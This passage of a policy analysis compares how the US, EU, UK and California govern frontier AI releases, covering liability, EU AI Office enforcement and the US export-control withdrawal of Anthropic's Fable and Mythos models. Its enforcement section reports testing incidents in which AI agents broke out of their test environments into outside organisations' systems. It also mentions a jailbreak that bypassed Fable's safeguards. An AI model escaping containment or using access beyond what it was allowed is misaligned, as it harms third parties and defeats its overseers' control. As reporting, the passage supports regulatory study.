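The common view that the United States has lighter rules therefore holds for federal rules before release, but not for liability in a state like California. American plaintiffs can also hire lawyers who charge only if they win, and usually do not have to pay the other side's legal fees if they lose. In Germany, the loser generally pays both sides' costs. These differences make Americans more likely to sue.

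Liability varies considerably among U.S. states. Many limit punitive damages, and Nebraska does not allow them. A chatbot's terms of use may also require private arbitration, which has no jury. If American courts decide that chatbot answers are information or protected speech, many claims could fail, and Germany's presumptions and disclosure rules might make its law stricter than American law for this kind of injury.

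Liability also has less effect when the possible harm is larger than the developer's assets. Albatross's developer had $300 million in revenue when it trained the model, so it probably could not pay for a $2 billion disaster, even if a court ordered it to. It therefore has less reason to prevent such a disaster than the size of the harm would suggest. This is one argument for combining liability with testing before release.

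## How release rules have worked in practice

The United States has acted more forcefully against frontier models than the European Union, despite having weaker statutes. It has no federal law on releasing frontier models, but in June its government forced Anthropic to withdraw two of them worldwide in a single day. The European Commission has had the power to order a frontier model off the EU market since 2 August 2026, but by late November it was still asking developers questions.

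### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The European Commission says its first choice is to hold "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and that it may use its formal powers where these talks are not sufficient. It had held such talks for a year before August and planned to continue them.

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is fewer than two people for each of the 21 companies that signed the whole Code of Practice. Many of those companies have no model near the frontier, which reduces the work, but the AI Office also has to supervise developers that did not sign, such as Meta and DeepSeek.

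On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, who represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the supervisors had been very cooperative until then. In the requests, the AI Office assumes that a developer has checked whether its model poses systemic risk, prepared its documents, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about testing and security. A formal request is riskier to answer than an informal one, because the Act lets the Commission fine a developer for an incomplete or misleading reply.

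The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models. These may be the easiest way for such a small unit to find out what to investigate.

### Whether the AI Act covers an escape during testing

The AI Office's first hard case concerns two incidents that occurred during tests in the summer. An OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both developers. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the developers had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

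Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring how people use models. One question was whether developers run their models in environments they cannot escape. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that newer models are becoming harder to monitor.

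Some lawyers say the Act does not cover these incidents because Article 2 excludes "research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. On that reading, the Commission can ask about what a developer sells but not about what happens in its test environment, even if a test harms someone else.

The Commission has at least two possible replies. The first is that the exclusion ends when the model goes on the market. Stan reports that two OpenAI models took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, including Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6. OpenAI planned Sol's general release for 9 July and confirmed the intrusion later that month. If the test took place after the release, the exclusion would not clearly protect OpenAI for Sol, even if it does for the other model.

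Second, Article 2 does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", and the Commission could argue that a test falls into this category once the agent reaches another company's servers. This reply seems weaker, because the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and neither company intended its agent to leave the test environment.

Both companies have signed the Code, which covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act to conduct the Act excludes. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office has little authority during the months when a developer first learns what a new model can do.

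Some campaigners and researchers think the AI Office is moving too slowly. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several organisations and two members of the European Parliament asked EU leaders to follow the questions with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked for staff who can check claims about computing power and test results.

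### Missing training-data summaries

Outsiders can check whether developers have published the training-data summaries that the Act requires. AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, looked for them when enforcement began. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counts 39 published summaries and 20 models that should have had one but did not. The count excludes older models, whose deadline has not yet passed.

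If each summary covered one model, about two-thirds of the models would comply. The true share is uncertain because some developers publish one summary for a whole family of models, and the group had to judge which models need their own. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller version, but the group found none for Sol. OpenAI might argue that one summary covers both.

Most of the summaries earned a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No developer named the websites it had collected data from, although the official template calls for this information. The group could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, although DeepSeek, Alibaba and others had recently released models.

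A missing summary therefore does not seem to keep a model out of Europe. The duty to publish one is easy to meet and has little to do with danger, so missing summaries are weak evidence about how carefully developers test for severe risks. They do suggest that developers did not fear a fine in the first week of enforcement.

### Lapses in the UK and California

Voluntary testing in the UK has had uneven results. Time magazine reported in August 2025 that Google had given Gemini 2.5 Pro to the UK's AI Security Institute only after releasing it that March. In an open letter, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the safety commitments it had signed at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it had kept them. The commitments require signatories to assess risks before release and to explain what role governments play, but they do not require them to give any government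 early access, and Google had broken no British law.

In California, the first public complaint under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own safety framework required for a model with high cyber capabilities. According to Fortune, OpenAI answered that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. The complaint has no legal effect unless the state's Attorney General takes it up.

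### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse, and anyone could use it. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its trusted-access programme for defensive cybersecurity.

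Officials knew about the launch in advance. The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had both helped test Fable's safeguards in the preceding weeks, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had also told the US government about the planned release several times without hearing an objection, a source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

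On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that bypassed its safeguards. At least five other companies also called. Officials spent much of Friday morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Department.

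The letter required a licence before any foreign national could access either model, whether inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, whom the requirement did not cover. Fable was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

The law firm Spencer Fane writes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the 90-minute deadline came with the letter. Axios reports that it was given in a phone call about four hours earlier, when no legal order existed. If Axios is right, the government first asked the company to stop the release and used its legal powers only after the company refused.

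### The legal instrument

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of sensitive goods and technology. It normally publishes a rule that lists an item, and exporters then apply for licences. BIS can act more quickly by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and public rules have often followed.

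The letter could apply to people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreign national in California, this legally counts as an export to that person's home country.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers have raised doubts at several points:

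- **Whether a model is "technology".** The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. The letter named no such item.
- **Whether using a model is an export.** A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to let BIS control remote access, which suggests that members thought it lacked the power.
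- **Why the order covered every foreigner.** The military-intelligence provision concerns particular countries, but the order applied equally to Canadians and Germans.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) finds the government's legal basis at least plausible. An answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself count as controlled technology. If Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop such answers, a ban on all foreign access might have been the only way to prevent their export. The argument therefore depends on how well the filters worked, which the two sides disputed.

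The government might also point to distillation, through which a foreign laboratory could obtain some of the technology from Fable's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this would probably not be enough. The deemed export rule does not cover the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

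No court ruled on the legal questions the order raised, so the next company to receive such a letter will face them too. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts export controls from the usual rules on public consultation and the usual route to judicial review. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case when access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Spencer Fane represented Legion, so its criticism of the order comes from one side of the dispute.

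### The stated reason and CAISI's part

Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that the letter referred to the risk of military-intelligence use and threatened criminal and civil penalties, but did not mention cybersecurity. The public explanation came from people such as David Sacks, the former White House adviser, who said that the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

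Anthropic gives a very different account, in which the jailbreak got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic says that when it repeated the exercise, every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

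Anthropic itself ran the comparison and showed Moussouris the report. But anyone with the report and access to the older models could repeat the test, so it is better evidence than an official's description of a danger nobody else can examine. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* makes the best case for the government. Anthropic had itself decided that the model was too dangerous to release without safeguards. If those safeguards are easy to get around, Fable is dangerous too, and one minor bypass might be a reason to worry about others.

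CAISI, the government's testing centre, could have settled much of this. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). His answer does not establish that CAISI had examined Amazon's jailbreak before 12 June, which was less than a day after Amazon's call.

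CAISI's part in ending the dispute is clearer. It tested Fable's original safeguards and a new version, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that about the original version, its view is hard to reconcile with an emergency withdrawal. CAISI's own report might explain the difference, but according to the Center for AI Safety, only days before Fable's launch officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

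### How access returned

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign staff use the model again. The list had more than 100 US companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. The model with fewer safeguards was therefore the first to return, presumably because the government could control who used it.

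Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more of the harmless requests that come up in ordinary programming. It applies to Fable's users everywhere, so a decision in Washington made the product slightly more restricted in other countries too.

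Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the exact terms are secret and that the letter provides for no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic had strong reasons to accept, as it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026) observes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the sale.

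### OpenAI's restricted launch

While Fable was unavailable, White House officials asked OpenAI, without sending a letter, to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

OpenAI complied and released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on 26 June, but said publicly that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had shown the government the model for a month beforehand and had not expected officials to approve each customer. OpenAI set the general release for 9 July, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026).

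The restriction therefore delayed OpenAI by about 13 days. That is shorter than the 20 business days of testing that the EU's Code suggests, but developers can plan for the Code's testing period months ahead. OpenAI's experience also weakens the theory that the administration was only pursuing Anthropic, with which it had other quarrels, but doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI got a request before its launch while Anthropic got a recall after launching.

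The two cases are probably connected. A person familiar with the Anthropic order told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime", because no company would now defy the White House. Kessler similarly told Congress in July that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the process in the June executive order, which is formally voluntary.

### Objections to an unpublished order

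The Commerce Department did not publish the letter of 12 June. Bloomberg obtained and printed it four days later. Until then, customers had only Anthropic's description of the order that had shut off software they were paying for.

On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether other public models had the same capability, and who could decide to restore access. They also asked whether the department had followed the statute's interagency and public notice process before treating the models as an emerging technology. Kessler later confirmed there had been no interagency review and said the law did not require one for the kind of letter the department had sent.

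A government can reasonably keep the details of a jailbreak secret, because publishing them would teach people how to use it, but it can still explain its standard without describing the technique. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a threat because they fell short of Mythos, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. This is only a partial standard, because the official was anonymous and a developer cannot test its next model against "Mythos level" unless someone defines it.

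In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power a few days earlier and asked for protection against political favouritism, as Rozenshtein notes.

### Discretion compared with a statutory power

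The AI Act comes closer to what Anthropic described. It gives model developers the procedural rights in the EU's general market surveillance law, so an order to withdraw a model must meet conditions that the Commerce Department did not meet.

| | US letter of 12 June 2026 | EU order under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commerce Secretary | The European Commission |
| Reasons | The legal provisions, without details of the danger | The exact grounds |
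| The company's chance to reply | Phone calls on the day, and talks afterwards | At least ten working days beforehand, or a hearing afterwards if the case is urgent |
| Review in court | Without the usual route for challenging federal agencies | Before the EU's courts |
| Reach | Foreign nationals everywhere, and in practice all users | The EU market |

In an emergency the two might be equally fast, since the Commission can act first and hear the company later. In the following days, though, the Commission would have to explain what it thought was wrong, and the developer could respond, fix the problem or go to court. Anthropic, by contrast, spent two weeks negotiating with officials whose written order had not mentioned the jailbreak.

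One advantage of the US government's approach is that it could act against a danger no legislator had foreseen. A Commerce Department spokesman pointed out that the department had resolved its concerns in just two weeks. A statute can be too slow or too narrow, as the dispute over the AI Act's research exemption may yet show. Just Security suggests that the department may have had no option but a private order, because the United States had no broader safety rules to use.

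But discretion makes the risks of a light regime hard to estimate. A developer can estimate what the Code's evaluations will cost and when they will end, but not the chance that a competitor, an investor or an unhappy customer will call the White House three days after a launch. The written American rules are light, but for a model with strong cyber capabilities, the practical risk of interruption in 2026 was greater in the US than in the EU.

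The UK, Japan and Germany have very different rules, but the order ended access to Fable in all three on the same evening. Businesses whose software called Fable through the API lost access too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to check for tools that switch to the newest model automatically.

### Trusted access for European and British bodies

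The 26 June letter restored access to Mythos first for approved American organisations, including their foreign employees. A German engineer at an approved bank in New York could use Mythos to look for flaws in the bank's software, while a bank in Frankfurt had to wait. Governments and companies outside the United States had no date for regaining access, and European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington, according to Semafor. The European Commission had warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

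Project Glasswing has international partners, and Anthropic had extended access to Claude Mythos to about 150 more organisations shortly before the order. In its 30 June announcement, Anthropic mentioned the international partners without naming them and said it was still coordinating with the US government on when to give them access, although the licence requirement had ended that day. The government therefore seems to have kept some influence over which foreign users get access after its legal order ended.

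Officials were already concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. A foreign hospital or bank may therefore need approval from both the developer and the US government, and neither decision depends on how strict its own country's release rules are.

The UK's position was slightly better only before the launch, when its AI Security Institute helped to test Fable's safeguards. As written, the order of 12 June made no exception for allied governments, so the institute's British staff would have needed a licence like any other foreign nationals. Early access for testing also does not let a country's hospitals or power companies use the model to find their own vulnerabilities.

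European law could still add its own delay. Because Mythos has fewer safeguards than Fable, a signatory of the Code might have to justify Mythos's risks separately before supplying it to a European bank. This made no difference in June 2026, because the American order would have kept Mythos from the bank anyway.

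## How a company decides where to launch first

A developer chooses its launch dates within the limits that governments set. Its first launch normally includes its home country, and it releases the model in other countries the same day, later or never. A short calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much that choice depends on those countries' rules.

### The launch condition

For each market, the developer needs six numbers:

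- M, the monthly income from the market after the cost of running the model
- L, the fines and damages it expects per month, each multiplied by its probability
- C, the one-off cost of compliance
- V, the one-off cost of a separate version, including translation
- T, the months until a newer model replaces this one
- t, the months between the first release and the launch in this market

The value of launching after t months is then:

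(M − L) × (T − t) − C − V

The developer launches immediately if it has finished the legal work and no later date has a higher value. It launches later if the legal work isn't finished, or if waiting would reduce L, C or V by more than the income lost in the meantime. It never launches if the value is negative at every possible date.

The cost of compliance is hard to estimate. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that the AI Act could cost a project up to €400,000, or add up to 17% to its development costs. Neither figure is specific to frontier models, and the two differ widely for Albatross. At $2 per chip-hour, its 140 days on 25,000 chips cost $168 million, and 17% of that is about $29 million.

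### Three markets

Suppose Albatross will sell for 12 months before its successor arrives. Its developer is considering three markets: its home market, a large market with strict rules, and a small market with light rules. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | Home | Large, strict | Small, light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income (M) | 15 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Expected fines and damages per month (L) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
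| Compliance (C) | 2 | 6 | 0.1 |
| Separate version (V) | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Wait for compliance (t) | None | 1 month | None |
| Value of launching | 166 | 73.5 | 4.8 |

The small country gets Albatross on the first day, a month before a market worth 15 times as much to the developer. Light rules have changed the order of launch, but the large market still gets the model, and would even if compliance cost $29 million. The month's delay costs the developer $7.5 million, so it has a good reason to start the legal work a month earlier.

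Now suppose the small country adopts the large one's rules, with the same cost and wait. The value of launching there falls to −$1.55 million, so Albatross never launches there. Under those rules, a country is worth entering only if it brings in at least about $590,000 a month after expected fines and damages. If the small country instead accepted the tests and documents prepared for the large market, the cost of complying there would return to $0.1 million, and the country would get Albatross a month late. Strict rules put a small country's access at much greater risk than a large one's, but recognising another country's tests removes most of that risk.

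### When something else decides the order

A shortage of chips can reverse the launch order. Suppose the developer can serve only 500,000 foreign users in the first three months. The large market has a million potential users who would each bring in $8 a month, and the small one has 100,000 who would each bring in $5. From the second month, each user served in the small market takes capacity from a user in the large one who would bring in $3 more a month.

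Launching in the small country at once would lose the developer $1.5 million in income from the large market, leaving $3.3 million. Waiting three months would leave $3.45 million, so a developer that does not want to launch and then suspend the service makes more by waiting. It would then launch Albatross in the strict market after one month and in the lenient market after three.

Language can have the same effect. If translation and testing in the small country's language took four months, its light rules would make no difference to the launch date. A developer can do the legal and language work at the same time, so the longest task sets the date. Relaxing a rule brings the launch forward only if compliance takes the longest. Comparing Ireland and the UK is a useful check because both use English but only Ireland applies EU law, so language would not explain an earlier launch in the UK.

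A developer may also wait because it is unsure how a regulator will apply the law. A 10% chance of the AI Act's €15 million fine costs €1.5 million on average, about a week's income from the large market. A 10% chance of being ordered to withdraw the model soon after launch costs about $8 million, just over a month's income. Waiting a month for the regulator's answer might be worth it to remove the risk of withdrawal, but not to remove only the risk of a fine. A country whose regulator answers quickly can therefore get a model sooner without changing its rules.

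### The claim that strict rules drive AI abroad

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging where or how an activity takes place so that less demanding rules apply. It works best when the law applies to a step the company can move elsewhere. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, gives the example of Google Books. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair use defence, and then offered the service to Europeans as well.

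Companies face a similar choice about where to train models. *Permission to Learn*, by the British think tank Onward, argues that uncertainty about UK copyright law leads developers to train models in places such as the United States, Japan and Singapore. Stability AI, which is based in London, says it trains entirely abroad. This fits the claim but doesn't prove that copyright was the reason, because developers also need chips and cheap power.

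OpenAI made a similar argument when the UK consulted on its copyright rules. *Our response to the UK's copyright consultation* (OpenAI, 2025) presents the company's proposals as a way to make the UK "the AI capital of Europe". In the full submission, OpenAI warned that if copyright owners could easily opt out, only the richest companies would have enough data to train advanced models. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's prediction that investment and talent will go where the rules encourage AI development. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, and it named infrastructure costs as another factor in where companies train.

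Abiri also says OpenAI warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive development to places with minimal oversight. But in the document Abiri cites, a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI (2025) used the term to argue that China would benefit from American state laws because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. That benefit doesn't require any company to move, so the British submission is much better evidence that OpenAI expects activity to relocate.

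Even that prediction is about training, investment and talent, so it is of little use for predicting where a company will launch. Most release rules depend on where the customer is, so Albatross's developer could avoid the large market's compliance costs and delay only by giving up the $73.5 million it expects from that market. This may be why threats to leave are more common than departures. In May 2023, according to a Reuters headline that Abiri cites, OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the EU "if regulations bite". OpenAI has since signed the Code of Practice.

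The claim that companies relocate to countries with lighter rules assumes that moving an activity changes which law applies to it. One way to test this is to compare copyright rules on training, which a company can avoid by moving, with release rules, which it can't. Changes in copyright law should move some training between countries with similar power prices and access to chips, while changes in release rules should cause very little relocation. The App Association's *Antitrust at a Crossroads* predicts that capital and talent will migrate if the United States copies EU competition law, but the App Association is a trade body that opposes such rules.

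A company can also reduce its duties without moving. Yew and colleagues use the word "avoision" for conduct that follows the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. A developer might distance a model from the EU market on paper, or present a commercial release as scientific research to use an exemption. Yew and colleagues had found few documented cases under the AI Act when they wrote, and relied mainly on examples from other industries. Chrysler, for instance, imported a vehicle as a passenger car to avoid a tax on light trucks, then removed the seats so it would count as a light truck under environmental rules.

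### Whether rules really slow developers

Abiri's article responds to the broader argument that a country should drop safety rules to win an AI race. It rests on the assumptions that a lead will last, that rules slow developers substantially, and that arriving first makes the country safer. The second assumption matters most for launch dates.

Abiri gives several examples of regulation that did not slow companies down. The UK's financial regulator let firms test new products under supervision, which cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress introduced reforms and new funding. IBM reported that common standards on data origins cut the time it needed to clear outside data by 58%.

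These examples show that a well-run process is faster than a badly run one, but not that a company launches sooner with a process than without one, since a ten-month drug review still delays the launch by ten months. The IBM figure comes from the company's own account of its programme.

The evidence from China is more directly relevant, but it is mixed. Abiri reports that Baidu's ERNIE Bot waited about six months for its security assessment, but that most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks once the paperwork was standard. Six months was long enough to change the order of launch, though a few weeks may not have been. Abiri also accepts that badly designed rules can be expensive, citing research that found the Dodd-Frank Act raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

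Abiri also argues that a country gains little lasting advantage from dropping its safety rules, because the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on a popular ranking fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. This evidence may strengthen the argument about delay, since a company has less time to sell each model if rivals catch up quickly. A one-month wait costs Albatross's developer 9% of the large market's value if the model sells for 12 months, and 36% if it sells for four.

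The relevant measure is how much time compliance adds to the testing a developer would do anyway. Simplifying a regulator's procedure without relaxing the duty is a good test. If launches then come sooner, the procedure was causing the delay, and the country can speed up launches while keeping the protection.

### Following the strictest rule everywhere

A company can also respond to a strict rule by following it in every country. The law professor Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, because the rule often comes from the EU. After the EU required new phones to support USB-C charging, Apple put the connector on new iPhones worldwide.

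According to Lancieri and colleagues, a strict rule can spread beyond the market that adopts it only if that market is large and has a capable regulator, the product is costly to split into versions, companies can't easily avoid the rule, and other governments don't insist on something different. Apple's connector met the last condition because no other country cared much about keeping the old one.

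For Albatross, a separate version for the strict market costs $3 million. The developer could save that money by selling the strict version everywhere, but its extra restrictions might drive away customers in other countries. The other two markets bring in $186 million over the year, so selling a single version is more profitable if the restrictions reduce that income by less than about 1.6%.

The cost of separate versions depends on what the rule changes. A developer can reuse the EU's safety tests everywhere. Retraining a model for one country costs much more than adding a regional consent screen. The Brussels effect should therefore be strongest for testing and training, and weakest for features and privacy settings. Washington can have a similar effect, as it did with Fable's new filter.

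In a student paper on whether California could have a similar influence, Josephson (2024) describes a cheap way to release different versions of a model in different places. The developer can save a copy partway through training and release that copy where a compute threshold applies. Partly for this reason, Josephson concludes that rules on computing power are unlikely to spread through such influence.

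Releasing an earlier copy of a model to stay below a training threshold works better when the threshold is higher. A copy of Albatross below the EU's threshold would come from the first 11 days of its 140-day training run and be a very poor substitute for the finished model. A copy below California's threshold could come from day 116 and might be good enough to sell.

### Evidence on the Brussels effect in AI

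Privacy policies provide some direct evidence. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covers 11 providers in five countries. It uses 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 related documents up to August 2025, and compares successive versions sentence by sentence.

Tao and colleagues found terms from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in policies from several countries. Five providers, including China's DeepSeek, name a "data controller", the GDPR's term for the organisation responsible for personal data. Tao and colleagues see this as consistent with a Brussels effect. But a company that serves Europeans under one worldwide policy has to include the European terms, even if it gives nobody else the same rights. It would be better evidence if users in Brazil or India got the same deletion or opt-out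 rights as users in France.

Other findings suggest that companies treat regions separately. OpenAI has a European privacy policy, and xAI moved its European provisions into an addendum. Providers have also replaced the names of particular laws with phrases such as "applicable laws", which makes it easy to use the same text in more places without adopting the strictest rule.

The AI Act had left only "faint traces" in the providers' privacy policies. Of the 11 providers, only Mistral, a French company, referred to the Act explicitly. However, the Act's duties for general-purpose models began in the last month of the study. These duties mostly concern testing and documentation, so their effects are more likely to appear elsewhere than in a privacy policy.

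A company can follow EU rules worldwide even if no other government copies them. Few governments have copied them, according to *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations. One scholar it cites blames the complexity of the EU's AI Act, which combines product safety checks, tests for fundamental rights and voluntary codes. However, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) finds that the California, New York and Illinois laws together bring American rules closer to the EU's.

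CSIS argues that the rules evolved together between 2023 and 2025, with many of the same people involved, which could plausibly explain how they became similar without one government copying another. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a compute threshold while EU negotiators were still working on their rules for frontier models. Yoshua Bengio supported California's vetoed bill before helping to lead work on the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a vice-chair for the Code and co-wrote the expert report that influenced California's later law. The same few companies also commented on the proposals in each place.

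If CSIS is right, similar safety frameworks around the world are weak evidence of a Brussels effect, because many of the rules followed what companies were already doing. A better test would be a duty that the American laws leave out, such as the Code's assessment of large-scale manipulation. If developers that had never tested for manipulation began to do so after signing the Code, and applied the resulting safeguards to users everywhere, the EU's rule would be the most likely cause.

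### How governments and companies respond to each other

Theories of arbitrage and the Brussels effect both assume that rules are fixed. Lancieri and colleagues add that governments may change their rules in response to companies. In their account, a government first regulates activity on its own territory. A company then complies, leaves the market, or moves the activity elsewhere while trying to keep its customers. If the company moves the activity, the government can tolerate the move, enforce the law more strictly, or extend the law to activity abroad.

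Lancieri and colleagues think that companies rarely move to avoid a new rule, partly because they expect lawmakers to respond by extending its reach. One of their examples is the US CLOUD Act of 2018. An appeals court had ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, so Congress required American companies to hand over such data wherever they keep it.

Companies can also encourage governments to compete for them. A company that settles in a country with light rules brings jobs and exports, giving the government a reason to keep the rules light. Lancieri and colleagues say this happened in Ireland, and that Luxembourg and the Netherlands then offered similar incentives. In a shorter article, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe President Trump's January 2025 order on AI as a possible invitation for companies to move to the United States.

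This competition makes more sense for attracting offices than launches. The small country in the example would save the developer $100,000 by abolishing its remaining rules, but $500,000 by paying for the translation.

Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible results. Which one occurs depends mainly on how much governments disagree and how much companies gain from selling the same product everywhere.

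| Result | When it occurs | Example outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Separate local rules | Adapting the product is cheap, and governments tolerate some arbitrage | Consumer protection |
| Harmonisation | Differences are costly, and governments can agree | Cooperation on merger reviews |
| Brussels effect | Governments do not agree, but companies choose one version | USB-C chargers |
| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Google and Meta leaving China |

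One forecast is that AI rules will become mostly fragmented, with occasional cooperation, because governments consider AI too important to accept another country's rules. China's filing system and the American order against Anthropic fit this prediction, but the similar safety frameworks in the EU and three American states fit it less well. Smaller powers may also resist fragmentation. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, finds that countries such as the UK, Canada, Japan and Singapore prefer harmonisation and non-binding rules. A small market with its own demanding rules risks companies not launching their models there at all.

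The prediction depends on governments being willing to accept worse or more expensive models in return for control. Researchers could test it by checking what developers change between countries. Fragmentation is well advanced if developers train different models for different markets, but if they sell the same model with different filters and privacy notices, "separate local rules" is a better description.

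## Measuring launch delays in the EU and the UK

Actual launch dates are a better guide to the effect of release rules than calculations about a hypothetical model. In a 2026 study, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) examined 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. It compared each model's US release date with its release dates in the EU and the UK, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay.

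### How to measure a launch gap

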